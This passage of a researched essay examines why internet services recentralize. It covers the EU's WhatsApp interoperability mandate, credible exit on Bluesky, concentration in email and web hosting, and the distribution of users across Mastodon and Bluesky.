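Neither technical necessity nor corporate strategy alone explains recentralization. Google abandoned federation in Google Talk even though it worked, and the DNS root zone would need a single administrator even if no company had ever tried to close a system.

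The right remedy depends on these differences. Users of the root zone need accountable governance, which gives them a say in how its keeper behaves. Forcing the keeper to accept competitors would not help, because competing lists could give conflicting answers. Keeping Google Talk connected would have taken an interoperability mandate, a law requiring a company to let rival services connect to its own. A committee of stakeholders would have done little unless it could order Google to stay connected.

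Dealing with X's letters requires a different reform. Nitter needed only protection from being sued, since X did not have to build anything for it. Doctorow supports both legal protection for outsiders and mandates that require a company to cooperate. Mandates are easier to evade, because the company can cooperate slowly or badly. With legal protection alone, outsiders still have to keep up with every technical block the company invents.

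Nottingham is also open to mandates. Standards are voluntary, and commercial social networks long declined to connect with one another using a published format for social posts. A law could require them to. He warns that engineers would still need to write suitable standards, or regulators will get their specifications elsewhere.

### What Europe's messaging mandate has produced

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies this remedy to messaging by requiring WhatsApp to let rival apps connect for free. Meta (2024) explained that the requirement first covers messages and files sent between two people, and later expands to groups and calls. Meta has to be ready within three months of a request, although the connection may take longer to reach the public.

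The obligations took effect in March 2024. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) announced the first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, about twenty months later, in November 2025. Meta's *An Update on How We're Building Safe and Secure Third-Party Chats* (2024) had scheduled group chats for 2025 and calls for 2027. Group chats arrived only in December 2026, according to Stan's *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (2026). BirdyChat, now called Balsio, was the only app that supported them. Meta had still named just two partners, neither a major rival.

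Meta may not be to blame for all of this. The DMA requires WhatsApp to let rival apps connect, but they can choose not to, and some have reasons to stay separate, such as those Marlinspike gave for Signal. A small app might gain a lot from reaching WhatsApp's users, but an established one would give its users one less reason to persuade their friends to switch.

The terms also limit how useful a connection is. An outside app must match WhatsApp's encryption, sign an agreement with Meta and complete Meta's onboarding process. WhatsApp users then have to turn on outside chats before anyone on the other app can reach them. Encryption is a sensible condition, but Meta designs the gateway its competitors must use. The mandate has therefore created a new point of control, which regulators have to supervise.

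Regulators can act quickly against a specific refusal of access. Stan reports that in June 2026 the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore rival AI chatbots' access to WhatsApp. For ordinary messaging, the mandate has so far produced less interoperability than Google once offered voluntarily. In 2012 a person with a home server could message a Gmail user without any agreement with Google. But Google could end that arrangement at any time, which Meta cannot lawfully do in Europe.

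## The view that concentration does little harm if people can leave

A law like the DMA could help people even if few of them switch apps. If WhatsApp's users could leave easily, Meta would have a reason to treat them well, and it might not matter much that nearly everyone stayed.

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms used in this argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them put off leaving. Managers learn from lost customers that something is wrong, and they take complaints more seriously from customers who could go elsewhere.

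The technology writer Mike Masnick made a similar case about email in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019). Gmail is very popular, but a user who dislikes it can export their old mail and contacts, open an account elsewhere and still write to everyone, including Gmail users. Masnick thinks this gives Google a strong incentive to treat its users well. Facebook has a weaker incentive, because people who leave it lose touch with those who stay.

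Bluesky's developers use the term "credible exit" for the ability to leave an operator and keep one's identity, data and contacts, even if the operator does not cooperate. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* concedes that one company runs most of the network's services but calls the network decentralized because other providers could take over using the same data and protocols.

### The argument and what it implies

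The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users can take their identity, data and contacts with them.
2. A usable alternative exists.
3. Users notice when the operator mistreats them.
4. Enough of them would then move to hurt the operator.
5. The operator can foresee this, so it behaves.

If the argument is right, the threat of users leaving can keep an operator from mistreating them even if nobody leaves. This could be true even if one operator had 99 percent of users, which would put the HHI above 9,800.

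The software developer Dan Abramov, in *There Are No Instances in atproto* (2026), also thinks the usual counts are misleading. People often ask how many "Bluesky instances" there are, meaning servers like Mastodon's, which combine hosting with an app. Abramov replies that Bluesky's AT Protocol has none, because it separates the two. He compares this separation to the one between blogs and Google Reader, which collected posts from blogs hosted all over the web. Running many copies of Google Reader would not have made blogging more decentralized. He would instead ask whether people are moving to other hosts and making and trying new apps.

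These are better questions than the number of servers, but they still measure movement, and a threat can work without any.

### How much harm would users put up with?

Suppose a user, Ana, compares the next year with her current operator to a year with a rival. She stays as long as

harm imposed ≤ switching cost + the incumbent's advantage in quality.

The right-hand side is the most harm the operator can impose without losing her. The harm could be a higher price, more advertising or less privacy, as long as she can put a value on it. If moving would cost her $60 in time and lost data, and the operator's service is worth $20 a year more to her than the rival's, she will tolerate up to $80 of harm. If a better migration tool cuts the cost of moving to $10, the limit falls to $30. If moving were free, the limit would still be $20, but that much harm would leave her no worse off than with the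 rival.

Contacts can raise the limit greatly. Suppose Ana has 100 contacts, values reaching each of them at $2 a year, and can reach only people who use the same service. Each contact who stays behind adds $2 a year to her switching cost, or $200 a year if they all stay.

| Situation | Cost of moving | Quality advantage | Value of lost contacts | Most harm tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to move, all contacts reachable | $60 | $20 | $0 | $80 |
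| Easy to move, all contacts reachable | $10 | $20 | $0 | $30 |
| Easy to move, half the contacts leave too | $10 | $20 | $100 | $130 |
| Easy to move, no contacts leave | $10 | $20 | $200 | $230 |

If everyone is in Ana's position, the whole group would gain by leaving together once the harm passed $30, but nobody would leave alone until it passed $230. Between those figures everyone stays, however good the migration tool is. Masnick and Bluesky's developers care so much about letting people on different services reach one another because people could then leave without losing their contacts.

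### Leaving a host that does not want to help

When someone follows an account on Bluesky, the record stores the account's permanent identifier rather than its server or username, so users keep their followers when they move to another server. Users who have downloaded their posts and follows can also load them onto a new server, even if the old one has disappeared.

But redirecting her account requires using a secret key to sign a change to her entry in the identity directory. Bluesky's servers hold these keys for their users, because the developers expect many people would lose them. On Nostr, another social protocol, users hold their own keys, and nobody can restore an account if its key is lost, as Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols*.

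Christine Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote ActivityPub, the protocol behind Mastodon, objects in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (2024) that people who stop trusting Bluesky must still trust it to move their accounts. Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold replied in *Reply on Bluesky and Decentralization* (2024) that the company no longer held any keys to the accounts of people who had moved to their own servers, and could not take back their identities after a 72-hour recovery period. But he acknowledged that the "vast majority" of accounts had no independent key. Most people would therefore need their old host's help to leave, though the move is secure once complete.

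Blacksky, a community-run host, offers a web form that moves an account in 14 steps. The old host has to email the user a verification code, and a hostile host could refuse to send it. The form also gives the user a recovery key to save before the move becomes irreversible. A user who had registered such a key earlier and kept a backup would be much better able to leave a hostile host.

That takes foresight, which few people have about a service they still like. Newbold argues in *atproto progress* (2024) that recovery keys are worth having even if only institutions and people with a lot at stake use them. If a newspaper or a famous account can leave, the company has something to lose. This protects everyone else only if the company cannot give those accounts better treatment.

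Users still depend partly on Bluesky after a successful move. The company could refuse to publish a change to a user's directory entry, though it could not forge one, because each change needs a valid signature. Outside developers keep copies of the directory and could catch Bluesky altering old entries, but the copies would help a blocked user only if apps agreed on a replacement directory. In *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)*, Bluesky wrote that it still owned the directory and was setting up a Swiss association to take it over. Bluesky also owns usernames ending in bsky.social and could reassign them, which users can avoid by using their own domain name.

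The work of moving depends heavily on the tools. The blogger joladev, in *Migrating your Bluesky account the hard way* (2026), used a command-line program to move to a self-hosted server after an outage of a couple of hours. Blacksky's form is easier, but afterwards users of the Bluesky app have to change the "hosting provider" on the login screen or the app will not find their account. Anything a rival service cannot import, such as an AI agent's memory of its user, would make moving harder.

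### Will there be anywhere to go?

Lemmer-Webber draws the opposite lesson from Google Reader. People first read blogs with a variety of programs, many of them on their own desktops. Google's free service then drew so many users that, even though the format was open, a healthy set of alternatives did not survive. When Google shut the service in 2013, blogging collapsed as a main way of communicating online.

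Exit worked for individuals, who could export their list of blogs and load it into another reader, such as Feedly. But the export file didn't help bloggers whose audiences gave up on blog readers. Social networks were also drawing people away at the time, so it is hard to know how much of the decline Google caused.

The alternatives to Bluesky have so far become stronger. Besides hosting, the two kinds of service that matter most are relays, which gather everyone's posts into one stream, and app servers, which turn that stream into timelines and reply threads. In summer 2024 the software for both was public, but Newbold had not yet ticked off multiple independent services of either kind on the checklist. That November, Lemmer-Webber warned that a relay's storage needs had grown from one terabyte to about five in four months, and expected that a large corporation would always be at the center.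 By July 2025, according to Newbold's slides, *Interoperation in the AT Protocol Ecosystem*, a relay cost $34 a month to run and an independent app server for the whole network cost $200 a month.

A club could afford those prices, which weakens the objection about hardware. But they don't include moderators, legal advice or the extra machines needed if a million people arrived in a week. Newbold fairly points to the Internet Archive and Wikipedia as evidence that nonprofits can run large services, though both took years to build.

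People can also try an alternative without committing to it. According to Blacksky's migration guide, anyone with a Bluesky account can log in to Blacksky's web app and use its moderation and feeds. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), which describes an AT Protocol service for astronomy, names Blacksky and Eurosky as groups already working to keep the network going if Bluesky turns hostile. An alternative that people use for its own sake is less likely to decay than one that exists only for emergencies.

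### Who notices, and who moves?

Users notice a price rise or a flood of advertisements, but they may never learn that an operator has been reading their messages or showing their posts to fewer people. Bluesky's public data helps outsiders detect hidden posts, because they can compare what people posted with what the company's app displays. For private data, Masnick proposed encrypted stores that would let users see which services had used their data and revoke their access. Without something like that, the third premise fails for the harms that are easiest to hide.

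Even visible harm may drive away only the most attentive users. Suppose an operator has 100 users and gains a dollar for every dollar of harm it imposes on each. Ten alert users will leave if the harm exceeds $20, while the other 90 will tolerate up to $80. If the operator imposes $20 of harm, it keeps everyone and makes $2,000. If it imposes $80, it loses the alert users but makes $7,200. Limiting the harm to $20 would make more money only if at least 76 of the 100 users were alert. If easier switching lowered the other users' limit to $30, 34 alert users would be enough. Easier switching therefore protects even people who pay little attention, but a small group of experts with the skill to leave does not protect everyone else.

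Hirschman also saw that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, even though their complaints would have been the most effective. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway performed badly despite competition from trucks. Its most demanding customers shipped by road, and the railway could rely on public money to cover its losses. A social network may be more vulnerable to this, because a few people often write much of what everyone else reads.

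An operator could also respond to the threat of exit by making it harder to leave, as Twitter did when it shut out other companies' apps. Lemmer-Webber expects Bluesky's investors to push for this. If the company starts showing advertisements and users filter them out, closing off outside access would protect its revenue. Bluesky's staff have planned for this, with the slogan "the company is a future adversary". Lemmer-Webber still supports credible exit, writing in a separate post that it puts pressure on the organization to stay true for as long as it can. That pressure is greatest if the company has already given up the means of blocking an exit, so the transfer of the directory is especially important.

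### When everyone else stays

Marlinspike complains that Gmail is at the other end of his email anyway, a point he repeats in *My first impressions of web3*. His complaint applies even if people can leave easily.

The model can include harm that continues after a person leaves. Suppose the harm comes from Google reading Ana's mail, and 90 percent of her mail goes to or from Gmail users. Leaving is practical because she could still write to them from another provider, but Google could still read those messages, so moving would spare her only a tenth of the harm. If she would otherwise leave when the harm reached $30, she would now stay until it reached $300, when a tenth of it would be $30.

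Masnick's argument still holds for harms that affect only an operator's own customers. If Gmail raised its prices, closed Ana's account or filled her inbox with advertisements, she could solve the problem by moving, whatever her contacts did. Bluesky posts are public, so privacy matters less there, but reach matters more. Even if Ana hosts her account at home, the company can hide her posts from everyone who uses its app. She would get those readers back only if they switched apps.

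### Evidence for and against

A low number of departures doesn't prove that users are content. *If I ran Bluesky Product* compares Bluesky to GitHub, which almost every software team uses to store its code even though it has several working rivals. Those teams may be content, or they may find it too much trouble to move. PDS MOOver's *Find a PDS* lists roughly 42,000 accounts for Blacksky, which is consistent with either explanation.

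A better test is what happens after an operator makes its service worse. Masnick's view would gain support if users began leaving and the operator backed down, especially before losing many of them. If the service kept getting worse for years and people stayed, despite good migration tools and a comparable rival, the threat of users leaving would seem to have little effect on the operator. Evidence against the view would also include an operator blocking migration and losing few users, or the alternatives closing for lack of customers.

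The first premise, that people can leave, can be tested without a crisis. Bluesky could recruit a thousand ordinary users to switch hosts, have their old hosts refuse to help, and count how many were posting to their old followers from a new host a week later.

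## Did open standards keep operators replaceable? The web and email

People with their own domain names have been changing mail and web hosts for decades, so email and the web offer far more evidence than Bluesky does about whether users can leave an operator. Both run on published standards that anyone may implement. If open standards were enough to keep control spread out, control of email and the web should have stayed spread out.

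### How an email gets delivered

When Ana writes to ben@example.org, her mail program sends the message to her provider's server. That server looks up example.org in the Domain Name System (DNS) and finds its MX ("mail exchanger") record, which names the machine that accepts the domain's mail. Ana's server sends the message to that machine, and Ben's provider stores it until he reads it. The two providers need no agreement. Whoever owns example.org can move its mail to a new provider by editing the MX record, without changing Ben's address.

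The email standard dates from 1982 and did little to verify who was sending a message. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that until the late 1990s, many servers forwarded mail for anyone by default. Engineers have been adding protections since. By September 2021 there were 481 standards documents about email, compared with 298 about DNS.

Three of the additions matter most to a small server. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a signature that lets the receiver check that the domain's owner takes responsibility for the message. DMARC lets the owner publish instructions for handling messages that fail these checks. Passing them shows which domain a message came from, but a spammer can buy a domain and pass them too. Receivers therefore also consider reputation, which is the past behavior of a server and its domain,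 and a new or tiny server has little history.

Each large provider judges reputation in its own way, and Nottingham notes that a small server has little recourse if a large one decides its mail is unwanted. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for fewer than ten family domains, wrote in a comment on Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) that Google usually marks the family's mail as spam and Hotmail reports that the server is on a block list. Berezin replied that this is almost always Microsoft's internal list, and that requests for removal sometimes get no answer. Hager and Petrlic found that receivers reject some mail even when it is correctly authenticated and complies with every policy.

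Incoming spam is easier to manage. Holzbauer and colleagues tested greylisting, in which a server rejects an unfamiliar sender's first attempt and waits for a second. Because many spammers never try again, this cut spam by roughly half without affecting regular delivery. Any small operator can use greylisting, but there is no comparable technique for getting a small server's mail into a Gmail inbox.

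### Who handles the mail

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) provides the best historical measurement, covering 93,538 consistently popular domains over four years. Berezin reads the MX records of the million most popular domains every day. For *They Will See Johnny's Message*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) connected to the mail servers themselves.

| Measurement | Google | Microsoft | Self-hosted |
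|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Park and colleagues, August–September 2026 | about 29% | 20–22% | not given |

Self-hosting has not made a comeback, although the table seems to show one. Berezin's own figure for 2016 was 44.6 percent, so self-hosting has halved on that count too. The two counts differ because Berezin relies on the name in the MX record, which can mislead. For example, the record for the University of California, San Diego contains a university name that leads to machines owned by Proofpoint, a mail-filtering company. Liu and colleagues therefore checked the server's certificate first, then its greeting, and only then the MX record. In a test on 200 .com domains with distinct MX records, the records alone identified the right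 operator only 40 percent of the time. Berezin's figure for self-hosting is probably much too high, and the figures for Google and Microsoft somewhat too low.

It is easier to show that the two largest providers, Google and Microsoft, have grown. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) found that about 24 percent of popular domains had at least one MX record pointing to either company. Berezin now finds 38.6 percent, using a stricter rule that counts only a domain's main record.

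The HHI would hardly reflect this. On Berezin's figures it is below 900, assuming no other operator is bigger than Proofpoint, which has 1.9 percent. That is too low to count as even moderately concentrated under American merger guidelines. The index is low because thousands of small operators share the rest of the market, but those operators still need Google and Microsoft to accept their mail.

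Less popular domains are spread across more email providers. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million zones, most of them probably small business sites whose mail came bundled with web hosting. About three-quarters of the zones have their mail hosted outside Google and Microsoft, and German hosting companies alone handle more than 8 percent. But the survey gives a dormant shop's domain the same weight as a university's, and DNS Archive accepts that Google and Microsoft dominate business mailboxes.

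Counting domains also misses the companies that handle a message on its way. In *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, Li, Lu and colleagues examined 2.4 billion messages that Coremail, a Chinese provider, received in 2024. They selected the 105 million legitimate ones that had passed through at least one server between the sender's program and the server that finally sent them out. Microsoft took part in about 70 percent of these paths, and the HHI was 4,000. Only 4.3 percent of the sending domains ever handled this stage entirely on their own machines. Mail arriving at a Chinese provider doesn't represent the world's email, but a gap that large suggests that MX records understate how much mail Microsoft handles.

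### What a large operator decides for its customers

Park and colleagues measured which mail servers could use encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Someone who records encrypted mail today might be able to read it once such computers exist. About a third of the domains could receive mail with the new encryption, and Google handled about 87 percent of those. Microsoft offered it to none of its customers, including nist.gov, the domain of the American agency that standardized the encryption. Fewer than 850 domains that ran their own servers supported it.

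This is good evidence for Marlinspike's claim that one company can upgrade a service faster than many independent operators can. Webmail is a partial exception. In two weeks of September 2026, 3,261 domains that hosted their own webmail gained the new encryption, most of them probably through cPanel, a widely used program for managing web servers. Independent servers can evidently change quickly when they run the same software, but whoever ships the updates then largely controls those changes.

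Someone who runs a mail server still chooses who has an account, what to filter, how long to keep messages and when to change suppliers, and no provider can lock them out of their old mail. But they can't make other servers accept their messages, and they can't delete the copies that their correspondents' providers hold.

Mail server owners can't always insist on better security either. Park and colleagues set up a receiving server that accepted only the new encryption but still allowed unencrypted mail, then sent it messages from eight providers. Two used the new encryption. Google and Proton held the message back. Yahoo, Outlook, Zoho and Mailgun sent it unencrypted, so the stricter setting made those messages easier for others to read. The owner could refuse unencrypted mail, but would then receive nothing from anyone who uses those four providers.

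### The web, one function at a time

Anyone can still publish a website without asking permission. Getting the site to readers also involves hosting its pages, delivering them quickly, answering DNS queries for its name, issuing certificates, displaying the pages in a browser and helping people find them.

*Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study by Akiwate and colleagues, has the most careful measurements of the first few. It covers the 10,000 sites that Chrome users visited most in each of 150 countries, about 588,000 domains in all. For each site, the researchers recorded in May 2023 which company's network served the front page, which company answered DNS queries, and who had issued the certificate. Their scores, multiplied by 10,000, are within a point of the HHI.

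| Function | Average HHI | Most concentrated | Least concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | 1,429 | Thailand, 3,548 | Iran, 411 |
| DNS servers | 1,379 | Indonesia, 3,757 | Czechia, 391 |
| Certificates | 2,007 | Slovakia, 3,304 | Taiwan, 1,308 |

Cloudflare was the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon was. In Thailand, Cloudflare served 60 percent of the sites. When the team repeated the hosting measurement in May 2025, the overall pattern had barely changed, but Cloudflare had gained 3.8 percentage points on average. Its share in Brazil rose from 36 to 46 percent, and the country's HHI rose from 1,446 to 2,354. A talk summarized in *A Handful of Companies Control the Majority of the Internet's Core Infrastructure* (practicespace, 2025) describes the consolidation of DNS and web hosting as "extreme". That description fits Thailand better than the average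 country, where hosting is only moderately concentrated.

These numbers have two limitations. The study records who delivers a page to the visitor, and Cloudflare often delivers pages for owners who store them elsewhere and can drop Cloudflare without moving the site. A country can also have a low score and very little freedom. Iran has the most evenly spread hosting of all, with 65 percent of its popular sites on domestic providers, yet its government blocked access to the internet in June 2025.

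Certificates follow a different pattern. Slovakia has some of the least concentrated hosting in the world (497) and the most concentrated certificates. Websites could choose among tens of thousands of hosts, but all the sites in the study used 45 certificate authorities, and seven of those covered 98 percent of sites. Habib and colleagues don't think this is necessarily bad, because small authorities often struggle to operate securely and each additional one gives attackers another target.

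Browser makers have more power here than certificate authorities do, because a certificate is useless unless browsers trust its issuer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the large authority DigiCert mostly withdrew from Russia, and Russian sites turned to two others, Let's Encrypt and GlobalSign. The Russian government also set up its own authority, which the major browsers never accepted. Websites could switch between approved authorities, but even a government couldn't add a new one. Most people would probably welcome the refusal in this case, but a few browser makers made the decision for everyone. Several of the main browsers, including Microsoft's Edge, are also built on Chromium, the open-source project that Google started for Chrome.

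No open standard makes search engines interchangeable for publishers. A site's owner can change hosts but can't choose which search engine readers use. In August 2024 an American federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default.

### Two outages

On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, disrupted Slack, Snapchat and many other services for more than 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). Two automated systems that maintained DNS records for DynamoDB, an Amazon database, had overwritten each other's work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the database's address in one region then returned an empty record, so other programs could not find it. Other Amazon services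 relied on the database, and customers had trouble starting new machines. The monitoring company Ookla received over 17 million reports of problems at 3,500 organizations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

Amazon then switched off that automation worldwide until it could add safeguards, according to CRN's *Amazon's Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And 'Apology'*. Customers could only wait. InfoQ (2025) reported that they later debated whether to keep spare capacity in other regions or leave the public cloud altogether.

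When Cloudflare's network failed on November 18, many of the sites behind it were running normally on their own servers. Their owners could in principle have sent visitors there directly by changing the sites' DNS records. But in most cases Cloudflare requires customers to keep those records in its own DNS service, and by the company's account, most customers couldn't log in to its control panel that day because the login page relied on a Cloudflare bot test that had also failed.

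Being able to switch hosts protects customers from slow harms, such as a price rise, but it does little good in an outage that ends before the switch is complete. To stay online during an outage, a customer needs a second supplier already running, and most small sites won't pay for one. The AWS failure also exposed a limit of open standards. They govern how a site exchanges data with visitors' browsers, so a site made of ordinary files can move to any host, but a company that has built its product around Amazon's DynamoDB database may have to rewrite part of it before it can leave.

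### Where leaving works

The owner of an ordinary website can easily change hosts by copying the files to a new one and updating the DNS record. Within a day or two, visitors reach the new machine without noticing the change. An organization with its own domain can move its email in much the same way, and some do, though often just between Google and Microsoft. Liu and colleagues found that most of the American government domains that left Google between late 2019 and mid-2021 went to Microsoft.

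Podcasts are probably the best example of what open standards can do. A podcast is an RSS feed, a public file that lists the episodes and where to download them, and any app can read it. Apple has run an important directory since 2005, but the feeds and recordings stay with whatever host the podcaster chooses. Spotify tried to attract listeners with exclusive shows, most famously Joe Rogan's, but in 2024 it let that show return to other apps. RSS did less well for blogs, which lost much of their audience when Google Reader closed.

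Podcasting probably stayed open partly because listeners choose their feeds, whereas email can arrive uninvited from strangers. Podcast apps don't have to screen unknown podcasters, so podcasters never needed to build a reputation with a few large companies, as email senders do with mailbox providers. Apps can still promote some shows and make others hard to find.

### Which explanation fits which function

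Of the explanations, Marlinspike's best fits the work of running servers. Running them well became tedious, and as APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023) puts it, "We pay somebody else to do it for us". Even professionals avoid some of the work. Ashiq (2025) surveyed 117 mail operators about MTA-STS, a standard for enforcing encryption between servers. Nearly all had heard of it, but 48.8 percent cited its complexity as a reason for not using it.

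Getting mail accepted is better explained as a point of control. The DNS root and the browsers' lists of trusted authorities exist because everyone needs the same answer, but mail providers can differ on whether Kamath's mail is spam. Google's decision matters so much only because so many people read their mail there. The mail standard defines how to hand over a message and leaves every receiver free to refuse it. Without that freedom, spam would have made email unusable. Google and Microsoft benefit when small operators give up, but these measurements don't show that they filter mail for that purpose. The evidence for Doctorow and Wu's account of deliberate closure is much stronger in search, where a court examined the contracts.

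The view that concentration does little harm if people can leave holds up well for web hosting, at least for sites not built around one company's proprietary tools. For email, it holds mainly for people who own a domain. Most people don't, and no standard lets someone with a gmail.com address take it to another provider.

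## Does the freedom to move keep any one host from dominating? Federated social media

Mastodon and Bluesky are both designed to let every user change hosts and keep their contacts, which email allows only for people with their own domain. Bluesky does this better, because its designers built moving into the protocol, while people who move on Mastodon leave their posts behind. Yet one company hosts almost everyone on Bluesky, and no Mastodon server has anything like that share. If the freedom to move kept hosts from growing too large, Bluesky should be the less concentrated network.

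### How a post gets from Ana to Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben use different Mastodon servers and Ben follows Ana. Whenever she posts, her server stores the post and sends a copy to his, which adds it to his timeline. Only servers where somebody follows Ana receive copies. The post won't reach Ben if his server has blocked hers (Xavier, 2024, *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises*).

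Ana's server does almost everything for her. It supplies her address, which ends in the server's name, and runs the software behind her timeline. Its operator also decides which other servers she can reach.

Bluesky divides this work among separate services:

1. Ana's app sends the post to her personal data server (PDS), which signs it with her account's key and adds it to her public records.
2. A relay collects new posts from every PDS it knows about and publishes them in one stream.
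3. Labeling services read the stream and attach labels such as "spam" or "porn" to posts and accounts.
4. An app server reads the same stream and assembles timelines and reply threads.
5. Ben's app gets his timeline from the app server, then shows each post, hides it or covers it with a warning, depending on its labels and his settings.

Throughout, the other services rely on the identity directory to find Ana's PDS and check her signatures.

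Any of these services could become a point of control if everyone relied on the same one. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a study that adapts the protocol for AI agents, calls a relay's choice of which accounts to collect "the protocol's federation control point". If a relay leaves out a small host, that host's users disappear from every app that depends on the relay. Blacksky and others now run their own relays, so an app's developers could switch to one that includes the missing host.

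### What people keep when they move

To move on Mastodon, a user opens an account on a new server and sets the old account to redirect to it. The old server then notifies the followers' servers, which switch their follows to the new address. Posts stay behind, according to Mastodon's documentation, though advocates often say that people can take everything with them. The transfer also requires the old server to be running and its operator to be willing to let it send the notice.

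On Bluesky, Ana keeps her posts and followers when she changes hosts. According to Europe Atmosphere's campaign page *Your social media, at home in Europe*, only the end of a person's username will change, for example from bsky.social to eurosky.social. Someone who uses their own domain as a username keeps the whole username.

Nostr has no hosts in this sense, and its users hold their own keys. Ana's app signs each post and sends it to several relays, which on Nostr store posts as well as pass them on. Ben's app can fetch the post from any of them. If one relay drops Ana, she can publish through others, but her readers will see her new posts only if their apps check those relays.

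| | Mastodon | Bluesky | Nostr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | New address, with a redirect from the old one | Same permanent identifier, though the username may change | Same public key |
| Followers | Move if the old server cooperates | Stay | Stay |
| Posts | Remain on the old server | Move | Remain on whichever relays keep them |
| If the host vanishes without warning | Ana starts again | Ana needs a recovery key and a backup | Ana uses other relays |

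Nostr comes closest to making every operator replaceable, but collecting posts from many relays is slow. The popular Nostr app Primal speeds this up by gathering posts in advance on its own server, much as Bluesky's app server does. Primal's users can take their keys to another app, which limits the company's power over them, but even on Nostr, people have returned to a central service because it is convenient.

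### How Mastodon's users spread out

Raman, Joglekar and colleagues studied Mastodon when it was small (*Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, 2019). They used records from a monitoring site that contacted 4,328 servers every five minutes between April 2017 and July 2018. They also collected 67 million public posts, mapped who followed whom, and calculated what would disappear if particular servers failed. Losing ten servers would have removed 62.69 percent of the posts.

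The paper's opening summary says that 10 percent of servers hosted almost half the users, but its detailed results put 90.6 percent of users on the top 5 percent of servers. Both figures can't be true of the same users. The second fits better with the distribution of posts, since the top 5 percent of servers accounted for 94.8 percent of them.

Many of these servers also rented machines from the same few hosting companies. Raman and colleagues applied something close to Baran's measure of survival to the network of followers. The largest connected group contained 92 percent of users, but it would shrink to 46 percent if five hosting networks failed. Losing the three largest networks would remove about 70 percent of posts if there were no copies, but only 11.4 percent if followers' servers kept permanent copies.

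Newcomers have a good reason to choose a big server. In the study, about a fifth of the servers went offline during those 15 months and never returned, and 11 percent were unavailable half of the time.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many of its users joined Mastodon. Bin Zia, He and colleagues (2023), in *Flocking to Mastodon*, searched tweets and Twitter profiles for Mastodon addresses and matched 136,009 people to accounts on 2,879 servers. About 96 percent of them were on the largest quarter of those servers, though that was still about 720 servers. The best-known server, mastodon.social, received more people than any other, an example of preferential attachment, in which newcomers join whatever is already popular. Mastodon's developers strengthened this tendency in May 2023 by making mastodon.social the default in the official app, because having to choose a server had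 put people off.

On August 2, 2024, Xavier measured how active users were distributed across the whole "fediverse", meaning Mastodon and the other free software that uses ActivityPub. Half of them were on 20 servers, and 80 percent were on 189. Of the 21,146 servers, 82 percent had fewer than five active users.

These figures are enough to estimate the HHI. Mastodon.social had about 225,000 of roughly a million active users, a 22.5 percent share that contributes 506 points. The next 19 servers held another 27.5 percent, which would add about 40 points if they were equal in size and a little over 500 if one of them was nearly as big as mastodon.social. The total therefore lies between roughly 550 and 1,050, which under American merger guidelines is either unconcentrated or just inside the moderately concentrated range.

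The estimate leaves out Threads, Meta's social network, which had 150 million active users in April 2024 and had begun to use ActivityPub. Counting all of them would give Meta more than 99 percent of users and raise the HHI to about 9,870. Leaving Threads out was reasonable at the time because its users couldn't yet follow anyone on other servers, but an open protocol allows a company of Meta's size to join at any time.

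### Almost everyone on one company's servers

Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* estimated in September 2026 that Bluesky's own servers held 69.5 million accounts and that the nine largest independent hosts together held about 129,000. Bluesky's share was therefore 99.8 percent, and the HHI was about 9,963.

That calculation excludes 43.5 million accounts that Sifa classes as "Other / Junk". A single spam host registered nearly all of them in bulk. Counting them as one operator would lower the HHI to about 5,250. This apparent gain in decentralization would come from spam, and it would be far larger than the effect of all the independent hosts combined.

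Sifa's total also includes dormant and deleted accounts. But Rob (2025), in *Rotation Key Census, December 2025*, counted only recently active accounts, 4.1 million in all, and found nearly the same share on the company's servers, 99.7 percent. Including accounts that a bridge copies in from other networks lowers this to 99.18 percent.

Few people have used their freedom to move. Sifa counts 21,853 moves from Bluesky's servers to another host and 296 in the other direction. By comparison, bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics* recorded 23,203 new accounts in a single day at the end of November 2026.

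Mastodon's users moved far more readily. By late 2022, 4.09 percent of the people Bin Zia and colleagues studied had switched to a second server, nearly all of them after Musk's takeover of Twitter. They typically left a big general server for one devoted to their profession or hobby, such as history or AI research. They were following friends, since on average 47 percent of the people they had followed on Twitter who also came to Mastodon joined the second server at some point, compared with 11 percent for the first.

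A Bluesky user has no such reason to move, because people see the same posts wherever they keep their account. fig (2026) writes in *Introducing Hubble* that "your app experience is the same" on every host. Separating hosting from the app makes moving painless, but it also removes most of the everyday reasons to move. Mastodon asked its early users to choose a server, and many chose badly and later switched, while most Bluesky users never had to choose.

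### The independent hosts

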